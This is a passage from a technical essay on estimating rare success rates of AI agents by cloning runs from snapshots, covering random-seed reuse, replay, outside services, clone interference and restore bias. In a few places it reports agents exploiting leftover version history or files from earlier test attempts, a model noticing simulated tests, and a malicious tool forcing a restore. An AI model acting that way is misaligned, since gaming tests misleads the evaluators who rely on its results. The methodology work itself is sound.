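Restarting the generator from its original seed is worse, because the clones then reuse numbers that helped their parent reach the level. Suppose a tool fails half the time. A run reaches the level if its first call works and completes the task if its second call works, so h(x) is 0.5. Every parent that reached the level drew a first number that made its call work. Its clones use that same number for the second call, so they all succeed and the estimate is twice the true value.

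Pakhomov and Nijkamp observed this kind of rewinding in a test environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model and compared restored copies with the original run at 24 points. The snapshots matched the original data exactly but left out the random number generator's position. Five copies restored from each snapshot, in processes started with the original seed, agreed with each other at all 24 points. But they differed from the original at 9 points with a 5% tool failure rate, and at 20 points with a 20% rate. Saving the generator's position removed every difference. The differences did not change the final result because the script kept retrying failed calls, but an agent might give up or try something else.

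For splitting, a new seed is better than a saved position. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) describes tests of how agents recover from failures in which several continuations start from one frozen checkpoint, each with a different seed. The seeds should also differ between parents. If all 1,000 clones start with seed 123, they draw the same random numbers.

In adaptive splitting, a clone with a copied seed would repeat the ending of the run it came from, which breaks the independence condition in the proof by Bréhier and colleagues. The estimate may still be unbiased, but the evaluator can no longer rely on the theorem to show that it is.

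Sharing random results between runs can change some averages but not others. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) studies caches that store the result of a tool call and return it to every run that makes the same call. In a simple training model, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Training should discourage the second action because its average reward is lower. A method based on plain averages does so whether or not the runs share results. With groups of 64, a common method that also divides by the spread of rewards within a group gives an average update of −0.079 when results are separate but +0.298 when they are shared, so sharing makes it encourage the worse action.

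Fixed splitting uses a plain average, so a cache that draws a fresh result for each batch of clones does not change that average's expected value. The cache can still lose a lot of information. When Gupta ran 32 scripted runs through an existing cache, the software made only two real tool calls, and all 16 runs that used a tool with variable results received that tool's first result.

### Duplicated random numbers in cloned machines

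Programs on the agent's machine also draw random numbers for passwords, encryption keys and identifiers that are supposed to be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes how copied machines can repeat these numbers at Amazon Web Services. Starting many virtual machines from one snapshot saves time, but they all start with the same memory and so can draw the same random numbers.

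The operating system's kernel keeps a pool of randomness, often called entropy, which a restore can refill. But many programs take a seed from the kernel only once, at startup, and then use their own generator. Refilling the pool doesn't change those generators, so two clones can still produce the same supposedly unique identifier. Similarly, branches in DeltaBox, the sandbox built by Dong and colleagues, share one running kernel that can give each of them fresh random numbers, but a clone inherits its processes' memory, including any generator stored there.

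Brooker and colleagues compared three ways for programs to find out that they need a new seed:

- **VM Generation ID.** The software running the virtual machine gives it a new 128-bit random number after a restore or copy. Microsoft introduced this in 2012, and its cryptography library uses it.
- **System Generation ID.** This proposed Linux version is a counter that programs can watch. It also lets the platform wait until every watching program has reacted before giving the machine any work.
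- **Wipe on suspend.** A program marks the memory that holds its generator, and the kernel erases it when the machine pauses for a snapshot. The program finds zeros there and draws a new seed.

Each of these needs support from the program or a library it uses. A script that an agent wrote halfway through a task probably won't have that support, so the evaluator may have to reseed the script's random number generator directly or accept that the clones will share some random draws.

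A refresh should also replace only the generator and keep the values it has already produced. Brooker and colleagues point out that wiping memory can keep secrets out of a snapshot. This helps security, but the clone loses part of its parent's state if the program needs one of those secrets and can't fetch it again.

Memory layout creates a similar conflict. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that clones may have the same layout, which can help an attacker, and suggests randomising it again at each restore. In a test of hacking ability, the parent may already have worked out where a program keeps its data. If a restore changes that address, the clone has to find it again.

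### When the model's output depends on the server

Copying a seed matters less when the model can give different output for the same seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and the answers matched in none of four comparisons. On a server they controlled, they matched in all 34. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends recording the seed but not treating it as a guarantee of identical output.

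Servers process many users' requests together, and *CoRun* (2026) identifies the changing batch size as a main reason why the same prompt, settings and seed can produce different tokens. The processor may add the same numbers in a different order for a different batch, and because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues that found such differences across batch sizes and hardware, even when the model always picks the most likely token.

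Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured the effect on coding agents by copying runs partway through and continuing them with the same model at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. With one small model, 90% to 96% of the copies took different actions from the original at some point. With a larger model, stored in a different compressed format, about half of the copies never took a different action. None of the 359 copies changed whether the agent solved its task, but the models solved at most 3% of tasks, so there was little room for change.

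This noise is harmless if parents and clones face the same mix of server conditions, because it is then just another source of fresh randomness, and p is an average over those conditions. At ordinary temperatures, the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens is probably much larger.

Splitting can itself change the conditions, though. Fifty clones may send the same long context at the same moment, so the server handles their requests in one large batch and computes the shared context afresh. It may have handled their parent's request alone, using values cached from earlier turns. *Vosti* (2026) notes that a continuation can depend on whether the server kept those values or recomputed them. The clones' chance of success could then differ slightly from h(x), and running more clones wouldn't remove the difference.

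I expect this error to be tiny, since there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour success over failure. Sending the clones to servers that use a more compressed version of the model would be a bigger concern. Evaluators can reduce both risks by keeping hardware and settings the same and running clones alongside ordinary runs.

They could also remove the noise. Batch-invariant software gives the same result whatever the batch size. *CoRun* instead fills every batch to a fixed size while the model generates text. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for batch-invariant processing cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. Exact repeatability helps when checking a restore, but splitting doesn't need it. At temperature 0, it would make clones behave identically unless the environment introduced differences.

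### Repeating the recorded actions

An evaluator without a usable snapshot can replay a run by starting a new environment and repeating the recorded actions. This often works well in self-contained environments. Gonuguntla replayed 11,702 commands, and 99.99% returned the same success or failure code as in the original run. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that rerunning the recorded code reproduced 1,037 of 1,040 final database states exactly, and the other three differed only in a randomly drawn delivery time.

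In a random environment, however, replay can leave the machine in a state that contradicts the transcript. In the guessing game, the new program draws a new code. The evaluator repeats the agent's five wrong guesses, and half the time one of them is now right. If the evaluator ignores that reply and attaches the old context, the context still lists the correct number as a wrong guess. On average, this halves the clones' chance of success, just as restarting the program did. Checking return codes might not catch the problem, because the program can run successfully whether it prints "right" or "wrong".

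The exact fix is to keep a replay only if it reproduces every observation and reaches the level at the same step as the original run. In the guessing game, this leaves the five codes the agent has not tried, each equally likely.

To see why this works in general, let e₀, …, e_T be the environment's states up to the level at step T, and let ρ(e₀) be the probability of starting in e₀. As before, a, o and c are the actions, observations and contexts, π gives the model's action probabilities, and P describes the environment. The probability that an ordinary run passes through these states and produces the recorded transcript is

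$$\rho(e_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid c_t)\,P(e_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid e_t,a_t)$$

The transcript has to include everything that entered the context, including any summaries. It then fixes every context, so the factors π are the same for every possible sequence of hidden states. To find the probability of one sequence given the transcript, we divide by the total over all sequences, and those factors cancel:

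$$P(e_0,\ldots,e_T\mid\text{transcript})=\frac{\rho(e_0)\prod_t P(e_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid e_t,a_t)}{\sum_{e'}\rho(e'_0)\prod_t P(e'_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid e'_t,a_t)}$$

A replay repeats the recorded actions without querying the model. The probability that it passes through a given sequence of states and reproduces the recorded observations is exactly the numerator. Discarding the replays that produce different observations divides this probability by the same denominator. The remaining machines therefore have the correct distribution of hidden states, and the evaluator doesn't have to calculate any of these probabilities.

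If the level depends on something outside the transcript, both sums include only sequences that first reach the level at step T. In the earlier example of a monitor that the agent can't see, codes 6, 8, 9 and 10 would pass a check of the replies alone, but checking the step rules them out and leaves only the true code, 7.

Zainullina and colleagues are right that replay can't reliably reproduce one specific state, but splitting doesn't require that. The derivation assumes, as their model of agents does, that the environment affects the agent's choices only through what the agent observes. It also assumes that the new environment starts with the same probabilities and follows the same rules as the original.

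### What replay with rejection costs

Suppose a run took 20 steps to reach the level, and each step has a 0.9 chance of reproducing its recorded output, given that the earlier ones matched. The share of replays that survive is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

The evaluator therefore needs about eight replays per clone, or 8,200 for the 1,000 clones in the running example. Stopping each replay at its first mismatch reduces the average number of repeated actions per clone from about 164 to 72. Dong and colleagues measured 14 seconds per restore for their replay method, so eight full replays would take about two minutes. That is acceptable for a run that lasts hours, particularly since replay makes no new calls to the model.

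Replay quickly becomes impractical as runs get longer. If each step matches the original 90% of the time, about one in 38,000 replays of a 100-step run matches at every step. At 99%, about one in 2.7 does, so making the environment slightly more predictable can help more than making replay faster.

The number of replays needed also depends on why the run was unusual. If only 2% of runs reach the level because the agent rarely finds the right approach, replaying the actions reproduces that approach, so the agent doesn't have to find it again. But if the agent always takes the same actions and chance in the environment lets them succeed only 2% of the time, at most one replay in 50 will reach the level. The evaluator then has to keep replaying until the same rare outcome recurs, which splitting was meant to avoid.

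Evaluators should keep replaying each parent until it has its full number of clones. Giving up on parents whose replays keep failing would skew the sample of entry states against runs with a lot of randomness.

### Timestamps and approximate matching

Exact matching fails when a command prints the current time. A replay an hour later won't reproduce that output, even if nothing important has changed. Random identifiers and login credentials cause the same problem.

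Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They accepted a replay only if its printed output, database changes and test results matched the record. With the settings they reconstructed for the original runs, 42 replays passed. Resetting the random seed before every step raised this to 68. Of the 29 replays rejected without resetting, 25 were rejected only because a credential's expiry time had changed. When they let those 25 finish, 24 ended with the recorded database changes and test results, and the other ran out of time.

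A replay can safely ignore text such as a printed time when comparing outputs if that text reveals nothing about the hidden state. But if the guessing program uses the current time as its seed, the time printed in the transcript determines the code. A replay that ignores the printed time may then leave the clone with a code that was impossible in the original run.

Even exact matching can miss differences in credentials that a program never prints. One AppWorld run logged in 20 times but printed only its first credential. Its replay passed the check with or without resetting the seed. With resetting, every login returned the same credential, as in the original run, so logging out also disabled the printed one. Without resetting, the logins returned different credentials, and the printed one still worked after a logout. This replay therefore broke the assumption that the environment follows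 the original rules.

Checking more than the printed output helps. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, lets the model continue only after environment-specific checks of recorded outputs, stored values and state fingerprints pass. But a check can't make the old context match a new machine. If the parent's context contains a login credential that the replayed machine never issued, the clone may be locked out on its next action. The evaluator can put the new credential into the context, but then the clone reads something its parent did not.

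## Clocks, outside services and clones that affect each other

A login credential works only with matching information held on another organisation's computer. Even a perfect copy of the agent's machine includes only the credential, because copying the machine doesn't copy that information or almost anything else outside it.

Suppose an agent has logged in to a cloud service, used most of its hourly allowance of requests, and emailed a supplier who hasn't answered yet. A full snapshot of the machine contains the credential and the text of the email, but not the service's records of the session and request count, or the copy of the email in the supplier's inbox. In Wu and colleagues' model, a restore returns parts of the agent to their state at the snapshot and leaves the outside world unchanged. A more complete snapshot doesn't change this. Wang and Zheng (2026) designed an operating-system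 feature for running several branches of an agent side by side, and they note in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that discarding a branch doesn't undo what it did over the network.

The environment e therefore consists of the machine, the outside services and the time. The chance of success depends on all three and on the context, but a snapshot with a saved context restores only the machine and the context.

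### A restore one hour later

Say a run reaches a level at 14:00 and a clone starts from a perfect snapshot at 15:00.

The login may already have expired. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, study session tokens, signed download links and similar items that an outside system issues for a limited time. An item issued at time $t_0$ with a lifetime of $\tau$ works at time $t$ only if

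$$t_0 \le t < t_0+\tau$$

If the service issued a one-hour token at 13:40, the parent had 40 minutes left on it when it reached the level, but the clone's token expired 20 minutes before the clone started. The clone can log in again if it has the password, but it may not be able to if a person approved the original login on their phone. Setting the machine's clock back to 14:00 won't help, because the service uses its own clock to check whether the token has expired.

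Open connections have a similar problem. The remote server has probably closed them, but the restored programs still list them as open, so the next request fails or hangs.

Other changes help the clone. If the parent had used 95 of its 100 requests for the hour, the clone gets a fresh 100. The supplier may have already replied, in which case the clone doesn't have to wait. But the clone has only one hour instead of two to finish a task due at 16:00, and a price that the agent copied into its notes may be out of date.

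Even the words in an agent's context can change meaning. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in their agents' saved state that depended on outside circumstances. The most common were "now", with 222 uses, and "current state", with 178. If an agent writes at 14:00 that a server is down "now", a clone that reads the note at 15:00 may take it to mean that the server is down at 15:00.

### A later date or an impossible history

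Some of these differences only change when the test takes place. If a website adds a page at 14:30 and the agent hasn't looked at the site yet, an uninterrupted run that started an hour later could have reached the same state as the clone. The estimate then partly describes runs from a later hour, which is often harmless.

The time of day can bias the estimate, though. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it doesn't measure the effect. Suppose that 1% of daytime runs reach a level and 10% of those succeed, while at night the figures are 3% and 20%. With equal numbers of day and night runs, the overall success rate is 0.35%. If the evaluator runs the clones at random hours, the estimate averages 2% × 15% = 0.30%, because most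 runs that reach the level do so at night, when they are also more likely to succeed, but only about half the clones run at night. Starting the clones soon after their parent reaches the level avoids this bias.

An expired login is a harder case. An ordinary run could also encounter one if a slow command kept it waiting for an hour. Perhaps one ordinary run in a hundred waits that long, but every clone in the example does. The clones therefore start from a possible state too often, and the proof of unbiasedness requires states to occur in the right proportions.

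Some combinations of agent state and service state can't occur in any uninterrupted run, however late it starts or long it waits. Wu and colleagues built an example around a mail service that remembers which mailbox is active and applies each new forwarding rule to that one. The agent selected a test mailbox, and the software saved a checkpoint. The agent then installed a forwarding rule there and switched to a real mailbox to inspect it. When the researchers restored the agent's task history from the checkpoint, the agent was again about to install the rule on the test mailbox, but the real mailbox was still active, so the rule went there instead. In this demonstration of an attack, a malicious tool provoked the restore, but an evaluator could accidentally cause the same mix-up by letting the parent continue past the level before starting its clones.

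### Actions that survive a rollback

The restored agent in the mailbox example didn't know that it had already installed the rule. The same kind of gap can make an agent pay twice. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that sends $500 to Bob and makes up a reference number for the transfer. The payment goes through, but the agent then crashes, and the software restores it to a point just before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

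In their test with a simulated bank and cloud provider, all 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, compared with none of the 10 without a restore. They used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the action, so the 100% rate may not hold elsewhere. Still, the mechanism should affect any agent that makes up its reference number after the restore point. If the agent chose the number earlier, the number is in the context and the bank can recognise the repeat. That protects the user but not a splitting estimate, because fifty clones would all send the same number, and the bank would make one payment and treat the other 49 requests as repeats.

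Restoring a run can also bring back single-use approvals that were already used. Zheng and colleagues found that a service that checked only an approval's signature accepted a used one in both of their attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused them all.

Careful record-keeping doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that took lasting outside actions: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. They made each workflow fail between taking the action and saving its record, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. When the action came first, recovery failed in 90 workflows. In that order, the agent can repeat the action because it has no record of it. When the record came first, recovery failed in 93, because an agent can skip an action that never took place.

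These rates are high because the researchers made every failure happen in the gap. An evaluator who splits runs chooses when to copy, and can wait until the service's answer is in the context. Even that may be slightly too early, because some services acknowledge a request before carrying it out. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, scheduled writes that took effect between 25 and 250 milliseconds after the acknowledgement. None of the 150 writes counted as successful when scored at the acknowledgement, but all 150 did when scored after they had finished. The evaluator should therefore let pending requests finish before copying a run and before deciding whether a clone has succeeded.

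Waiting doesn't help with anything the parent does after the level, or with what the other clones do.

### Fifty clones with one account

Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one subject of an experiment changes the result for another. Casheekar and Tangirala apply the idea to agent runs that share a service. Interference is a more serious problem for splitting than shared random numbers, which leave the average right, because clones that share an account can change each other's chance of success.

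Let $w_j$ be the condition in which clone j finds the service, and let x now stand for the rest of the state. The expected number of successes from one parent is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{R} E[h(x,w_j)]$$

The proof requires this sum to equal R·h(x, w), where w is the condition of the service when the parent reached the level. But each $w_j$ depends on what the other clones have done, so the sum depends on how many clones there are and the order in which they run.

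Three invented cases show how large the effect can be. In each, a clone that has the service to itself succeeds with probability h = 0.115, as in the running example. The clones of each parent run one after another.

- **Limited allowance.** The account has enough requests left for 20 clones, and the rest fail.
- **Account lock.** Each clone that finds the account open has a 5% chance of locking it for all later clones.
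- **Leftover solution.** The first clone to succeed leaves its solution in a shared folder, and every later clone finds and uses it.

| Case | Average success rate of R clones | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited allowance | $h\min(1,\,20/R)$ | 11.5% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Account lock | $h\,\dfrac{1-0.95^R}{0.05R}$ | 11.5% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Leftover solution | $1-\dfrac{(1-h)\,(1-(1-h)^R)}{Rh}$ | 11.5% | 46% | 85% |

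Nothing about a single run explains the 4.6% or the 85%. The 85% would also fall back to 11.5% if all 50 clones ran at once and finished before any solution appeared in the folder. The evaluator could change the estimate by a factor of seven just by changing the schedule, which is one reason to repeat the procedure with a different number of clones.

Real agents have used what earlier runs left behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from previous attempts. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that left instructions and files, which later runs found and used. These two cases don't show how common this is.

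Resetting the service between clones may not be enough either. Casheekar and Tangirala ran pairs of scripted runs in which the first run requested a write to a shared service and the second began by setting the stored value it needed. In 150 of 200 pairs, the write was delayed, and in all 150 it overwrote the second run's setup and changed its result. In the 50 pairs without a delay, the setup overwrote the write. There was no effect in any of 200 pairs when the order was reversed, when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the write to finish before resetting the service. The researchers chose the delays, so the 150 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

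When runs can't be separated, Casheekar and Tangirala suggest counting connected runs as a single unit. In splitting, treating each parent's clones as one unit would make the error bars more accurate, but the average would still be wrong.

Security fixes can make an evaluator's estimates less accurate. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused workflow after a single approval. In 36 of 40 test conditions, the approved action ran once for every process. Khan's repair lets one process continue and refuses the others, which is clearly right for a payment system. But if 50 clones inherit one approval and need it to succeed, the repair lets only one of them continue, and the estimate falls to a fiftieth of its correct value. Each clone needs its own approval, valid in its own copy of the service.

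Clones can also interfere with each other through the hardware they share. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on a benchmark of terminal tasks with different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. The experiment didn't involve clones, but the success rate might fall by a similar amount if 50 clones share a server that their parent had largely to itself.

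### Private copies of services

The most direct fix is to give every clone its own copy of each service. *CUBE* (2026), a proposed standard for agent benchmarks, lets one server run dozens of tasks at once, each with separate state. Separate copies prevent the clones from interfering with each other through the service's data, though they may still compete for the server's processing power.

Existing benchmarks mostly reset a service to its starting condition, but a clone needs the service as it was when the agent was cloned. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes WebArena, a benchmark that hosts its own imitations of real websites and requires a reset before each new evaluation. If an agent has put three items in a shopping basket by the time it reaches a level, its clones need a site with those three items in the basket. The evaluator therefore has to copy both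 the machine and the site's database when the agent reaches the level. Evaluators can do this for any service they host.

Resetting a service is much harder when someone else hosts it. *SCUBA* (2025) tests agents on Salesforce, a commercial platform for managing customer records. A full reset would require creating a new organisation account, which is impractical on a large scale, so *SCUBA* reverts only the settings that a task is expected to change. Any unexpected changes an agent makes remain after the reset. This shortcut is poorly suited to tests of dangerous abilities, which are partly a search for unexpected behaviour.

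### Simulated services and simulated time

An evaluator can instead replace the service with a simulation. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, 180 of the 300 tasks use substitute applications, many of which stand in for services that depend on user accounts, payments or live data. The substitutes take all their data from a fixed starting set, and each keeps its records in a local store. The evaluator can inspect this store, and so could presumably copy it when a run reaches a level.

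*ContractBench* also simulates time. Its services run on a virtual clock, so a token expires after a set amount of simulated time. If an evaluator saved and restored the clock along with everything else, the clone in the earlier example would still have 40 minutes left no matter when it started, which would solve the late-restore problem inside the simulation.

The drawback is that the estimate then describes an agent in a simulated world, which small omissions can make easier than the real one. Wang and colleagues tested 38 models on a benchmark that checks whether agents use items before they expire and pass them on without changing a character, which is easy to get wrong with a long signed link. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, though newer models have since overtaken it. A substitute service that accepted any link at any time would remove this source of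 failure. Splitting would still give an unbiased estimate of the success rate with the substitute, but not with the real service.

A simulation can also be harder than reality, for instance if it rejects an unusual but valid request that its designer didn't think of. Perfect restores can't reveal either error, because the parents and clones use the same simulation. The agent may also notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of the UK institute's simulated tests.

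### Recorded answers

Zheng and colleagues propose a different safeguard for agents that restart after a crash. Their software would log every irreversible action and use a language model to compare new requests with the log. If a request meant the same as an earlier one, the software would return the recorded answer instead of sending the request to the service again. It would block any other request until someone explicitly started a new branch. They haven't built or tested this system.

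Replaying recorded responses would suit a crashed agent that should finish what it was doing. It suits clones less well, because they are supposed to try different things and may make requests that have no recorded answer. Where a recording does exist, every clone gets the same result. That is fine for a web page that never changes. But if the service happened to be down when the parent made its request, all 50 clones would find it down too, even though most ordinary runs would have got through. Recordings are safer before the level, where the evaluator is trying to reproduce what has already happened.

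### Holding back outside actions

Software can also delay an agent's outside actions until someone decides whether to keep them. *Cordon* (2026) holds irreversible actions until it has checked the task as a whole. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, *Atomix*, that can run several branches of an agent and release only the chosen branch's emails. In their test of irreversible actions, it blocked all 500 messages that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

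Splitting has no chosen branch, so the evaluator counts every clone's result and then discards all their messages. This works if the task ends when the agent sends a message, because the evaluator can check the message in the queue. But *Atomix* gives the agent an artificial reply that its message is queued, and the recipient never sees the message. If the agent needs the recipient's answer to continue, every clone fails at that point, including those that would have succeeded in an ordinary run.

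*Atomix* also holds back only some actions. It makes a hotel reservation immediately and cancels it later if the branch loses, so other customers can see the reservation in the meantime. Fifty clones that each tried to book the last room would compete for it, and some cancellations might cost money.

None of these methods can copy another person. If an agent has exchanged ten emails with a supplier before reaching a level, each clone needs a supplier who remembers those ten emails and has never heard from the other 49 clones. A language model could play the supplier for each clone, but the estimate would then measure the agent's chance of persuading that model.

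## How imperfect restores bias the estimate

If the evaluator can't copy all of the parent's state, the clone may start from a different state. For example, a server that was running may have stopped, or the budget may have been reset to its full amount. How far these differences shift the estimate depends on how much they change the clone's chance of success, averaged over all the states the evaluator tries to restore.

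### The restore kernel

Suppose the evaluator wants a clone to start in entry state x. The restore produces a state x′, which may differ from x and vary between attempts. Let K(x, x′) be the probability of getting x′ when the intended state is x. Mathematicians call a table of probabilities like this a kernel, so K is the restore kernel. A perfect restore has K(x, x) = 1 for every x.

The state x′ can mix parts from different moments. Wu and colleagues point out that any part of the system the snapshot didn't cover can end up in a later or earlier state than the snapshot. A program that kept running through the restore is in a later state, which often gives the clone progress that its parent hadn't yet made. A program that restarted is in an earlier state, so the clone usually has to repeat some work.

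A clone that starts in x′ succeeds with probability h(x′), so a clone intended for x succeeds with probability

$$Kh(x)=\sum_{x'}K(x,x')\,h(x')$$

In the proof of unbiasedness for one level, a parent in state x produced R·h(x) successes on average. With an imperfect restore it produces R·Kh(x), and nothing else in the proof changes. If q is the probability that a run reaches the level, then

$$E[\hat p]=q\,E[Kh(X)],\qquad\text{while}\qquad p=q\,E[h(X)]$$

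The estimate is therefore unbiased exactly when E[Kh(X)] = E[h(X)]. Exact copying and redrawing a hidden fact from its correct distribution both satisfy this condition. A restore also satisfies it if its helpful and harmful faults happen to cancel.

x′ must include everything that affects the clone's chances, such as the model version and any filters around the model. If clones interfere with each other, K also depends on how many there are and the order in which they run.

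The formula doesn't provide a correction for the bias. The clones' observed success rate gives the average of Kh, but the evaluator wants the average of h.

### A database session that the restore loses

In the running example, 2% of runs reach the level and the average chance of success from there is 0.115, so the overall chance of success is p = 0.0023. Suppose that a quarter of the entry states include a live database session, which the agent opened earlier and can't easily reopen. The chance of success is h = 0.40 from those states and h = 0.02 from the others, so the average is still 0.115.

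| What the restore does | Average success chance of clones | Average estimate | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every state exactly | 0.115 | 0.0023 | 1 |
| Loses every session | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |
| Opens a session in every clone | 0.40 | 0.008 | 3.5 |
| Loses 30% of live sessions and opens one in 10% of the other clones | 0.115 | 0.0023 | 1 |

A restore could open a session in every clone if, for example, its startup script logs in to check that the database is working and leaves the connection open.

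In the last row, the faults cancel because states without a session are three times as common as states with one. That ratio depends on the agent. If a newer agent has a live session in half of its entry states, its true average is 0.21, but the same restore gives 0.172, which is 18% too low. A restore that is unbiased for one model may therefore be biased for the next.

Running more clones doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 starting runs and 50 clones per parent, a restore that loses every session usually gives an estimate between 0.00015 and 0.00065. With 10,000 starting runs, the range narrows to about 0.0003 to 0.0005, but it is still centered on 0.0004 rather than 0.0023.

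Repeating the procedure more times has no effect on the bias from a faulty restore. It does eventually fix the "apparent bias" that Bréhier and colleagues discuss, which occurs when too few repetitions miss the rare, very large estimates.

### Rare faults can dominate

Whether a fault that affects only 1% of restores can safely be ignored depends on how the faulty state's chance of success compares with the normal state's.

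Suppose that every entry state has h = 0.001, and that 1% of restores put the clone in a state with h = 0.5. This might happen if the software occasionally attaches a disk from a later snapshot, on which the task is nearly finished. The average success chance is then

$$0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.5=0.00599$$

The estimate is six times too high. Among 1,000 clones, about ten have the fault and produce five successes, while the other 990 produce one.

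To keep the bias below 10% in this example, the fault would have to occur in fewer than one restore in 5,000. Nobody has tested restores that thoroughly. Even the 347 tests of full machine snapshots by Wu and colleagues, which found no faults, can't rule out a fault rate of about 0.9%. If faults at that rate gave clones a 0.5 chance of success, the estimate would be more than five times the true value.

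If the 1% of faulty restores had made success impossible instead, the estimate would be only 1% too low. Rare faults that lower the chance of success cause a large error only when they affect the states that produce most of the successes. Suppose that one entry state in a hundred has h = 0.5 and the rest have h = 0. A restore that fails on exactly those promising states affects 1% of clones but reduces the estimate to zero. This is plausible, because a run that is close to completing a very hard task has probably done something unusual, and restore software is least likely to handle unusual states well.

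### Discarding failed restores

Some restores fail visibly. The snapshot won't load, or a program crashes as soon as the clone starts. An evaluator may want to discard these clones and replace them with clones of other parents.

In the session example, suppose that 60% of restores fail when the parent has a live session and none fail otherwise. The states with live sessions made up a quarter of the total, and only 40% of their clones survive. The average success chance of the clones that run is

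$$\frac{0.25\times0.4\times0.40+0.75\times0.02}{0.25\times0.4+0.75}=\frac{0.055}{0.85}\approx0.065$$

The correct average is 0.115. The estimate therefore falls from 0.0023 to 0.0013, even though every clone that runs is a perfect copy of its parent.

More generally, if f(x) is the probability that a restore of state x fails, discarding the failures changes the average to

$$\frac{E[(1-f)\,h]}{E[1-f]}=E[h]-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)}{1-E[f]}$$

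Here Cov(f, h) is the covariance, which is positive if restores fail more often in states with a high chance of success. Discarding failed restores doesn't bias the estimate if the failures are unrelated to the chance of success. But a live session or a half-finished background job may both help the agent and make the machine harder to restore, so the covariance seems more likely to be positive, which would make the estimate too low.

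Counting each failed restore as a failed run gives an even worse estimate in this example, an average of 0.055. As with replays, it is better to retry the same parent until it has all its clones, provided the failed restores have no side effects, such as using up login attempts. An evaluator who knows the failure rates could also increase the weights of the surviving clones. Here, each clone with a live session would count 2.5 times as much.

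### Errors over several levels

With several levels, a successful clone comes from a chain of restores, and each can add an error. We can find the total error by imagining that we replace the perfect restores with imperfect ones, one level at a time.

As before, let γₙ(x) be the probability that an ordinary run reaches level n and enters it in state x. Let γ̃ₙ(x) be the matching quantity for clones that have gone through imperfect restores at all the earlier levels, with their weights taken into account. Define

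$$A_n=\sum_x\tilde\gamma_n(x)\,h(x)$$

This is what the estimate would be on average if every restore from level n onward were perfect. No restore takes place before the first level, so A₁ = p. If there are m levels, Aₘ₊₁ is the average estimate when all m restores are imperfect. Moving from Aₙ to Aₙ₊₁ makes just one more restore imperfect, the one at level n, so h(x) becomes Kₙh(x):

$$A_{n+1}=\sum_x\tilde\gamma_n(x)\,K_nh(x)$$

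Adding up the differences between successive values gives the total bias:

$$E[\hat p]-p=\sum_{n=1}^{m}\sum_x\tilde\gamma_n(x)\,\bigl[K_nh(x)-h(x)\bigr]$$

Each level has one term, which measures how much the restore at that level changes the chance of success, averaged over the states in which clones actually arrive. If the restore at the first level permanently loses a password, the restore at the second level can't lose it again, so that password contributes nothing to the second term. The terms can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. If no restore lowers a state's chance of success, every term is zero or positive, and the estimate can't be too low on average.

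For a bound on the total, suppose that no restore changes any state's chance of success by more than a fraction δ:

$$(1-\delta)\,h(x)\le K_nh(x)\le(1+\delta)\,h(x)$$

Then each Aₙ₊₁ is between (1 − δ)Aₙ and (1 + δ)Aₙ, and after m levels

$$(1-\delta)^m\le\frac{E[\hat p]}{p}\le(1+\delta)^m$$

With δ = 0.1 and ten levels, the estimate could average anywhere from 0.35 to 2.6 times the true value. To guarantee that the bias over ten levels stays within about 10%, each restore must be accurate to about 1%.

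The bias reaches its extremes only if every level adds a new error in the same direction. A restore that always drops the agent's latest reasoning could come close to this, because the agent produces new reasoning at each stage. A restore that permanently loses one login would do damage once, and later levels would add little.

Del Moral and Gerber (2026), in *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations*, use the same kind of sum for a broad class of step-by-step processes, which Hodgson and colleagues explain are closely related to splitting. Del Moral and Gerber's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the total error stays small if every single-step error is small, however many steps there are.

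However, the theorem doesn't give the same guarantee for p. It concerns how the surviving runs are distributed over states, whereas p is a product of the chances of passing each stage, so small errors in those chances can still multiply. The theorem's conditions also make the effect of old errors fade as the process continues, but an agent that has lost its only copy of a password may never recover.

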